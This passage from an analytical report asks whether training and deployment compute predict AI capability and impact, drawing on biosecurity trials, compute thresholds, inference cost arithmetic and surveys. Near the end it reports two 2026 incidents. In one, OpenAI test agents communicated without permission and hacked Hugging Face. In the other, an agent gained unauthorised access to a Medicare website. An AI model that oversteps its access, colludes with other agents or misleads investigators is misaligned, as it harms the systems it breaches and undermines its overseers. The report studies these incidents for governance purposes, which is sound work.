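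The trial also shows that people can use a model heavily without it having much effect. Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials.

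Hong and colleagues compared participants who had access to models with participants who did not, but they did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. Their result is good evidence that high scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. It is weak evidence of how much more a better model would help, and they warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and judged samples without knowing which group had produced them, which limits the potential for bias.

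Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more alarmed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, they argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model may give sound guidance that a beginner still cannot carry out.

The cyber and biology results may differ because biology needs more than information. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing as remaining barriers to misuse, though it thinks they are weakening. An attack on a network needs little beyond a computer. Differences between the tests may also contribute to the gap. Mythos Preview appeared about ten months after the trial began, and it worked alone, whereas the models in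 the trial could only answer questions from a novice, who did the physical work. Repeating the trial with newer models would show how much of the gap comes from biology itself.

### Revenue and capability

Revenue is a rough measure of how much customers use and rely on AI. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in August 2026 that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Fifteen points is slightly more than the gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models.

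This is weak evidence that capability causes use. AI Futures Project also puts growth in the index at 15 points a year, and says that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. The relation therefore shows little more than that both rose steadily over the same period. Anything else that rose steadily, including the date, would fit about as well. It would be more informative if the pace of capability growth changed and revenue growth then changed too. But according to Epoch AI, the index's frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so recent data contain no such change.

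Higher revenue probably also leads to more capable models, since it pays for the chips and researchers that produce the next model. AI Futures Project acknowledges other influences, including profit margins and the share of compute that companies devote to serving customers. It also does not expect the relation to stay the same, and assumes that revenue is now growing by five to seven times a year while the index still gains 15 points.

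Revenue can also misrepresent use. Commenters on AI Futures Project's post pointed out that competition between equally good models could hold revenue down however capable the models became. Another objection was that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from trial projects and from commitments that suppliers finance. Revenue also leaves out use by people who run a free model on their own computers.

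Capability must matter to some extent, because few customers would keep paying for a model that could not do their work. Researchers could find out how much it matters by comparing companies at a single date, or by following one company's customers after a rival releases a better model.

### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too fast, for governments to rank models by compute. It gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

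These examples compare parameter counts, which exaggerates the case against compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but the 6 × N × D formula gives it about a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B still outperformed Falcon 180B with that smaller amount of compute, which supports a milder version of Hooker's point.

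Her arguments about risk are a stronger objection to inferring impact from compute. Two models with the same training compute may pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. Risk also depends on the system around a model. Connecting a model to a search engine, software tools or other models can make it much more capable with little or no additional training compute.

Hooker accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise and leak private data. But these problems already appear in models trained with far fewer than the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. She concludes that no particular threshold has scientific support.

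Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes existing rules inaccurately. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk, citing Hooker in support, but argue that it can still serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

The two works also draw different conclusions from research showing that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker concludes that a compute figure can miss a dramatic change in risk. Heim and Koessler argue that such improvements help most models, and sometimes help large ones more, so they are unlikely to lift a model above others with vastly more pre-training. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

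Events since Hooker's essay support her view of the speed of change. Reasoning models arrived about two months later, and within another year GPT-5 had outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. Heim and Koessler have the better argument on whether a crude measure can be useful. Hooker herself would keep compute as one part of a broader index of risk, and much of her criticism is of using it alone. Missing a dangerous model that used little compute is a more serious problem for a filter than flagging a harmless one that used a lot, because the harmless model is only examined unnecessarily, while the dangerous one isn't examined at all.

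### Specialised models with little compute

Biological design tools are the clearest case of models that may have a large impact without much compute. *Foundation Models for AI-enabled Biological Design*, a 2025 survey of the field, describes models that propose new proteins, drug molecules and DNA sequences. Heim and Koessler say specialised biological tools generally use about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. Data quality matters much more for these tools, and there is little research on whether they follow scaling laws.

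Such tools can still outperform much larger models at the tasks they were built for. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress in biotechnology to specialised tools and biological foundation models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. It cites work that used RFdiffusion, a protein-design tool, to produce proteins that bind to their targets about as strongly as antibodies used in medicine. It also reports that biological foundation models still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, such as the effects of mutations in viruses.

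A specialised scientific model can need little compute to train. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) estimates that several models that generate microscope images of cells took between about 4 × 10^17 and 8 × 10^18 FLOP to train. A single A100 chip at its full rated speed could perform the largest of these runs in about seven hours. These models do not design anything, so they indicate only how little compute a specialised model can need.

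Other biological models are large. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, two-thirds of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. An earlier protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times the reporting threshold of 10^23 operations that a 2023 United States executive order set for biological models. Yet Hooker sees no clear sign that xTrimoPGLM and its peers pose more risk than earlier models did. Judging models by compute can therefore mean overlooking a powerful small tool or singling out a large model that poses no special danger.

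Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a threshold low enough to include the smaller tools would also cover a very large number of researchers, most of them doing harmless work. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

General-purpose models may also make specialised tools more useful to people without much training. Hong and colleagues found that the general models in their trial often failed at choosing DNA sequences, but they note that newer biology-specific systems, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences. A person who combines a general model with such a system may achieve more than either would allow alone, and the training compute of each would not indicate this. For risky models trained with little compute, Heim and Koessler propose relying partly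 on rules separate from those for general-purpose AI.

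## How much compute does it take to put a model to wide use?

Developers train a model once, but running it takes compute every time someone uses it. The argument for measuring compute in deployment is that inference compute gives an idea of how widely people use a model. A short calculation estimates how many chips a given number of users requires, but the result can differ fiftyfold between models.

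### From one token to a billion users

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, but running the finished model takes only two. If N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and T is the number of tokens it reads and writes, then

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

The compute that trained a model could therefore process three times as many tokens as the model saw in training.

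Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose each user's requests and answers total 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 words. Suppose also each chip performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about a third of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision. One chip can then serve 3,200 users. A million users need about 310 chips, and a billion need about 310,000.

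Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so deployment will have used more compute than training once users have processed more than 46.8 trillion tokens with it. A billion users would reach that total in under five days, while a million would take almost 13 years.

The assumed chip speed is close to one estimate of speed in practice. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, which together could perform about 10^25 operations a day. That comes to 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100.

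The figure of 10,000 tokens is much less certain, because people use models so differently. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 handled around 19 trillion tokens a day when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. That is about 24,000 tokens a day per user, although some of the tokens came from other companies' software, and the estimate depends partly on a guess about the length of messages. Heavy users use far more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, an average of more than 20 million per employee per day, which is over 2,000 times the figure in the example.

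### Memory, long conversations and busy hours

The formula counts only operations, but the chips also have to hold the model in memory. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 405 gigabytes. Five 80-gigabyte chips hold only 400 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs six, even for a single user. The million users in the example would need about 52 copies.

The model also needs the 75 gigabytes left over on those six chips, to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and each user needs a separate one. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that standard performance models leave out this need for memory capacity. In practice, a system producing tokens may be using little of its arithmetic speed and little of its memory bandwidth,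 the rate at which it can move data out of memory.

Bandwidth matters because a model generates one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for each one. When many users are served together, known as batching, each reading serves all of them. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is serving one person or several hundred. By Epoch AI's formulas, the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second with one user and about 670,000 with 870 users. Beyond 870, the speed of the chips' arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users no longer raises the total. A company with few users therefore needs far more compute per user than a company with many.

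These figures assume that the hardware works perfectly. When Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured runs of a similar model, the estimated output of a rack fell by more than a third, to about 400,000 tokens a second.

Longer conversations require more operations per token, as well as more memory, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones in a step called attention. The formula 2 × N × T leaves out the operations for attention. For Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds about 8% to the operations per token after 8,000 tokens of text and doubles them after about 98,000.

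Together, these limits have a large effect. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the total was 20 billion tokens a second. With requests 16 times as long (128,000 tokens), which are common when a model works through a large body of computer code, the total fell by a factor of 40, to 500 million tokens a second.

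Demand also varies over the day, and a company that wants to answer promptly must have enough chips for the busiest hour. If use at the peak were twice the average, serving the billion users in the example would take about 620,000 chips instead of 310,000. The company could use the spare chips for research at quiet times.

### How the same number of users can need fewer chips

Using fewer parameters for each token saves the most compute. The table applies the example's assumptions to four open-weight models, with one byte per parameter.

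| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Chips for a million users | Chips for a billion users | 80-gigabyte chips to hold one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 310 | 310,000 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 1.05 trillion | 38 | 38,000 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 29 | 29,000 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 6 | 6,200 | 1 |

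Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek-V3 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 therefore needs only about an eighth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, and one copy takes more than twice as many chips as a copy of Llama 3.1 405B. This design saves a lot of compute for a company with millions of users, but much less for someone running a single copy.

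Smaller models need fewer operations and less memory, but they usually perform somewhat worse. Developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, as Nvidia did with Minitron 4B. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip were no more than about a year behind the frontier on several measures.

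Better software also gets more output from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, so the chips read the main model's weights fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Newer chips have improved at inference faster than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision had grown only 2.6-fold. An estimate of AI's possible reach based only on operation counts would have missed much of that growth.

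### The price of a task

Prices give some idea of how these savings add up. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run AI models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Counting the tokens matters because a reasoning model may charge little for each one but use very many. They then fitted this regression to each benchmark:

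log(price) = constant + a × log-odds of the score + b × time + remainder

The coefficient b measures how fast the price falls for models that score equally well. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, that price fell each year to between a fifth and a tenth of what it had been, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. A third benchmark, a set of software engineering tasks, had only 21 data points, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

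Prices can fall without any saving in compute, since competition may force companies to accept smaller profits. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can offer to run, so large profit margins are hard to keep. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. At that rate, a service that needed 310,000 chips for a billion users would two years later need about 35,000 for the same quality of answer, even without better hardware.

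A company may not save that much, because its customers may want better answers. Gundlach and colleagues found that, without holding performance fixed, the price of running the science and software benchmarks stayed level or rose over the period. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, which used up the savings. Running the software benchmark cost thousands of dollars for some models.

The most recent releases have made comparable work cheaper again. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic attributed this to both lower prices and greater efficiency, so the compute per task may have fallen by less than 40%.

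If a company's deployment compute doubles, the company might have three times as many users and a more efficient model, or the same number of users and a model that uses twice as much compute for each.

### How AI companies divide their compute

The available accounts of AI companies do not support the claim that these companies use most of their compute to run models rather than train them. Sastry and colleagues made that claim about AI compute in general. The table shows compute spending in US dollars.

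| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Share spent on serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

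The quality of these figures varies. Epoch AI based the OpenAI row on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, and those documents included projections for the last months of the year. It also had to assume how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. The row for Anthropic in 2025 also comes from press reports, and Epoch AI estimated the cost of inference from a reported profit margin. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

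The row for Anthropic in 2026 uses Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's share-sale filing. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Including free use of Claude raises the 2026 share to at most 34%. Spending on paying customers more than doubled, but their share fell because spending on research and training grew about fivefold.

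Whether inference uses more compute than training depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research and synthetic training data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, so about every hundred days it spent as much on inference as on the whole year's final training runs. The example's prediction that deployment soon overtakes training is correct for a popular model's own training run, but not for a company's research as a whole.

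The accounts also count some inference as research and training, including the compute used to generate synthetic data and Anthropic's internal use of Claude. If they sorted compute by the kind of calculation instead of by its purpose, the share for inference would be higher, though no public figures show by how much.

These companies also don't represent all AI compute. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Even the OpenAI row leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Sastry and colleagues could still be right about AI compute as a whole, but the evidence from these companies doesn't show that they are.

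Spending also depends on how many chips a company can get. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Customers wanted more that quarter than the company could supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. Spending can therefore rise faster than the number of operations, and a shortage of chips can hide how many people would use a model if they could.

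### Users and tokens in 2026

A leading developer has more than enough chips to serve short conversations to a large part of the world's population. OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each used 10,000 tokens a day on a model like Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI would need about 375,000 chips to serve them. That is a little over a fifth of the roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated the company had in May 2026.

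Google handles even more tokens, partly because it uses models to summarise search results. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of May 2026, Google recently put its total at 1.2 billion tokens a second, which is just over 100 trillion a day. This total very likely includes the tokens its models read. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 130 million a second. That is less than 1% of what Epoch AI thinks the GB200 and GB300 chips could produce for requests of ordinary length.

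The newsletter also cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology publication, that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. At the example's chip speed, processing them all would take over 13 million chips with Llama 3.1 405B and about 1.6 million with Mistral Large 4. The compute needed for a given amount of AI use therefore depends heavily on which models people use.

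Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold, and expects a shortage soon. The estimate of demand may be too high. Google processed about 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, and its monthly total only roughly tripled over the next ten months. Epoch AI calls its measures of demand imperfect, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. The totals count tokens from a small model that summarises a search page the same way as tokens from a large one that writes software.

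### What a training cluster can do when training ends

The chips that train a model can usually run it too, so a developer that has just finished a large training run has the hardware to put the model to wide use straight away.

The formulas for training and inference give a simple estimate of how wide. If a developer trained a model on D tokens in t days, and the chips work as efficiently at inference as they did in training, then

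tokens the cluster can process per day ≈ 3 × D / t

The number of parameters and the number of chips both cancel out of the estimate. If Llama 3.1 405B had taken a hypothetical 100 days to train, the same chips could process about 470 billion tokens a day, enough for 47 million users like those in the example. With a larger cluster and a shorter training run, the developer could serve more people afterward. The estimate is somewhat high because chips tend to run further below their rated speed during inference than during training. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips run at only 5% to 30% of their rated speed during inference.

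Actual clusters are large enough for very wide use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. That many chips could serve a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to between 130 million and 320 million of the example's users. GPT-4.5 is probably larger than Llama 3.1 405B, so the same cluster could serve it to fewer people.

The number of copies a cluster can run depends on what counts as a copy. If a copy is a set of weights in memory, 100,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold about 16,700 copies of Llama 3.1 405B. But each set can work on many conversations at once. At the example's chip speed, the cluster could write 37 million tokens a second, enough for about a million simultaneous streams of text at 35 tokens a second. This estimate ignores the compute needed to read requests.

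Expressing this capacity in human terms is even harder. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. One method divided the company's daily tokens by an estimate of human thought, about 240,000 tokens per working day, and gave 80 million workers. Another used the number of tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, and gave between 2.4 million and 24 million. These figures don't measure how many jobs the models could take over, because most jobs include tasks that a model cannot do.

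Forecasts for the next generation of hardware are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each at 50 times human thinking speed. This depends on the scenario's assumption of large gains in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that does not require a superintelligent model. By that estimate, the memory in all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

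A developer that serves customers from its training cluster has less compute left to train its next model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool for all kinds of work. A developer can change how it divides its chips between serving and training without buying or moving any, so an outsider who counted the chips would see no difference.

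## Does more deployment compute mean more impact?

With more chips, a company can serve a model to more people. For this to mean more impact, wider use must also tend to have larger consequences. Sastry and colleagues describe this relation as a correlation and qualify it in two footnotes. It is not linear, because some answers matter far more than others. Impact also depends on the field in which people use the model, and some users pose much higher risks than others.

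### What the claim assumes

Two simple identities show what has to hold for compute to track impact:

impact = number of uses × average effect of a use

deployment compute = number of uses × average compute per use

Compute is a good guide to impact only if the effect of an average use is proportional to the compute it takes. Compute per use varies widely between models, and the effect of a use probably varies even more.

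The average effect of each use may fall as use grows. People tend to start with the tasks where a model helps most, so later uses add less, and doubling the compute less than doubles the impact.

A few uses may also outweigh all the others. Suppose a billion requests each save someone one cent's worth of time, for a total of $10 million, and one further request helps a criminal do $50 million of damage. That request takes about a billionth of the compute, but the damage is five times the total benefit of the other requests. Compute is therefore a better guide to benefits that come from many ordinary uses than to rare, severe harms.

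### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Software is a good place to test the claim, because researchers can follow what AI produces until it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used public records and Microsoft's internal data to find out when each developer adopted three kinds of AI tool. The earliest suggests code as the developer types, the next is an agent that writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the most recent is an agent that completes a task alone.

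Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same calendar week one year earlier. A comparison with current non-adopters would have been less reliable, because many of them may use AI privately. The table shows a developer's activity after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the activity expected without those tools.

| Measure | Multiple |
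|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Lines of code are the measure closest to deployment compute, since a model generates code token by token. They rose about seventeenfold, while releases rose by only 30%.

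Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck. Someone has to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up this work much less than the writing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of one stage is

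Y = (½ X^−3 + ½ H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. With the same human effort, no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. An AI tool that could do the reviewing as well would loosen this limit, so the weak relation between code and releases may not last.

The effect shrinks further between release and use. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new applications had almost no users. These applications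 may be of low quality, or users may need more time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which from the data.

Something similar may have happened to books. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

The developer results do not come from an experiment, so adopters might have been about to get busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and they also applied the same method to coding tools without AI as a check. A more serious gap is that the study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have its largest effect. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same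 thing with coding agents. Software built for internal use never appears in an app store, so flat downloads do not show that the extra code had no value.

Figures for all of GitHub have the same weakness as counts of code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that the creation of public software has accelerated since coding agents appeared in early 2025. GitHub now has about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md, which hold instructions for such agents. But according to the paper, these measures include inactive accounts and projects, and do not show how much more usable software exists or whether agents caused the increase.

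### More companies use agents, but few report more profit

The McKinsey survey allows a broader but rougher comparison of use and effect. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports online responses collected in May and June from 1,719 people, who came from 97 countries according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, the share that had expanded their use of AI agents beyond pilots rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37%.

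The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the two figures cover different groups. The use of agents rose only in large organisations, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. The profit figure covers organisations of every size. It is fairer to compare the profit figure with the share of all AI-using organisations that were expanding any kind of AI across the business, which rose from 38% to 44%.

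A yes-or-no question about profit can also miss growth. An organisation whose profit rose by 1% because of AI last year and by 3% this year would answer yes both times. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. If the effect on profit were growing quickly in many organisations, this share should have risen.

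All these answers are self-reported, and few managers can separate the effect of AI on profit from everything else that changed in a year. Respondents were more positive about their own productivity than about their organisation's profit, and 80% said AI had made them more productive. The time employees save raises profit only if the organisation uses it to produce more or cut costs. Only 14% of respondents at organisations that use AI said it had contributed to a fall in staff numbers over the past year, whereas 32% had expected a fall in the previous survey.

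The survey partly supports the claim that more use brings more impact. The 6% of organisations with the largest gains were more than twice as likely as the others to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. But nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The survey cannot show whether the spending or the redesign produced the gains, or whether organisations that were already doing well spent more.

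No published study appears to compare the tokens people use on each kind of task with the economic value of the results. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether more deployment compute means more impact. Companies now have a reason to collect the data, because managers who have to justify spending on tokens will want to know which tasks are worth it. In a survey co-authored by Michael Chui, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. Chui adds that the number of tokens used has grown faster than their price has fallen.

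### The Hugging Face breach

Two security incidents in 2026 had large consequences despite involving a small amount of use. In one of them, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 of these took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

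The exact numbers may be inaccurate. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the breach, to search records that would have taken far too long to read by hand. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI said that the breach did not affect its customers' data. The direct damage was therefore limited, but what the agents did without human direction alarmed many people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than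 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her personal judgment about potential impact, and others could reasonably put more weight on the modest damage.

By a rough calculation, such a group of agents needs little compute. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents wrote 35 tokens a second and read eight tokens for every one it wrote. With a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and chips as fast as those in the earlier examples, the whole group would need about 1,000 chips, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's estimated total. Agents that keep long records of their work need more, but even ten times as many chips would be well under 1% of the total, too little for someone watching only OpenAI's total compute to notice.

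### One agent on a Medicare website

The second incident involved a single agent. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned it to research medical spending, and it gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

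One run by a single agent had large political consequences in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. The Australian government still set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the incident strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027.

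OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, which partly supports the claim that more compute means more impact. If one run in a billion led to a serious breach, a company with a thousand runs would almost certainly have none, while a company with five billion should expect about five. Total compute would then roughly indicate how many incidents to expect, but not which run would cause one or how bad it would be. The estimate also assumes that runs are independent, but in the Hugging Face breach hundreds of agents shared what they had learned.

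### Harm before release

Neither incident came from a product that customers were using. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products have. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model, which did most of the hacking. The agent that entered the Medicare website was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

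The unreleased model had no outside users, so a measure of impact based on users would have been zero. Its compute would also have been left out of a measure of deployment compute if a regulator counted only the compute that serves customers, and not what companies record as research. A regulator who wants to use inference compute as a sign of possible harm therefore also has to count internal use.

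Sastry and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024. They wrote that a model used only inside a company could cause serious harm, and that the risk might even be greater because an internal model can more easily access private code and data, including its own weights.

### Why regulate development as well as deployment?

Sastry and colleagues discuss internal use as part of their wider argument that deployment rules alone cannot prevent the most severe harms. They give two reasons.

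Regulators cannot reliably find every deployment, because a copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and anyone who has the weights can pass them on. Criminals or a foreign state may also steal weights that a company keeps secret, and such users are hard to monitor and have less to fear from legal penalties. Measuring compute can still help a regulator find the organisations with the most capacity to run models. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that regulators could ask cloud companies to shut down a harmful model, but this works only after someone has traced the harm to that model.

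Their other reason is that some harms are out of proportion to the scale of use. A person could use a model in an ordinary setting to design a dangerous biological or digital virus, which could then spread far beyond where the model ran. A regulator who examined only the widest deployments, or only the most sensitive ones, such as models with access to a power grid, could miss this use.

Governments regulate most products when companies sell them or people use them, for example by banning the sale of goods that fail to meet a standard and holding manufacturers liable for the harm their goods cause. This approach has advantages for AI. A regulator can judge a medical chatbot by how it treats patients, and a developer whose model harms nobody has little extra work. Rules on development have to apply before anyone knows what people will do with a general-purpose model, so they burden some harmless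 projects.

Sastry and colleagues accept that rules on deployment will be part of any system for regulating frontier models, but answer that governments already control the inputs to a technology when misuse or accidents could be severe. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers certain chemicals that can be used to make weapons, and many states restrict the sale of nuclear materials. The comparison is limited because the convention covers specific chemicals with a known link to weapons, whereas the same chips can train a model for almost any purpose. Controls on compute would therefore affect far more harmless activity, unless they applied only to the very largest users.

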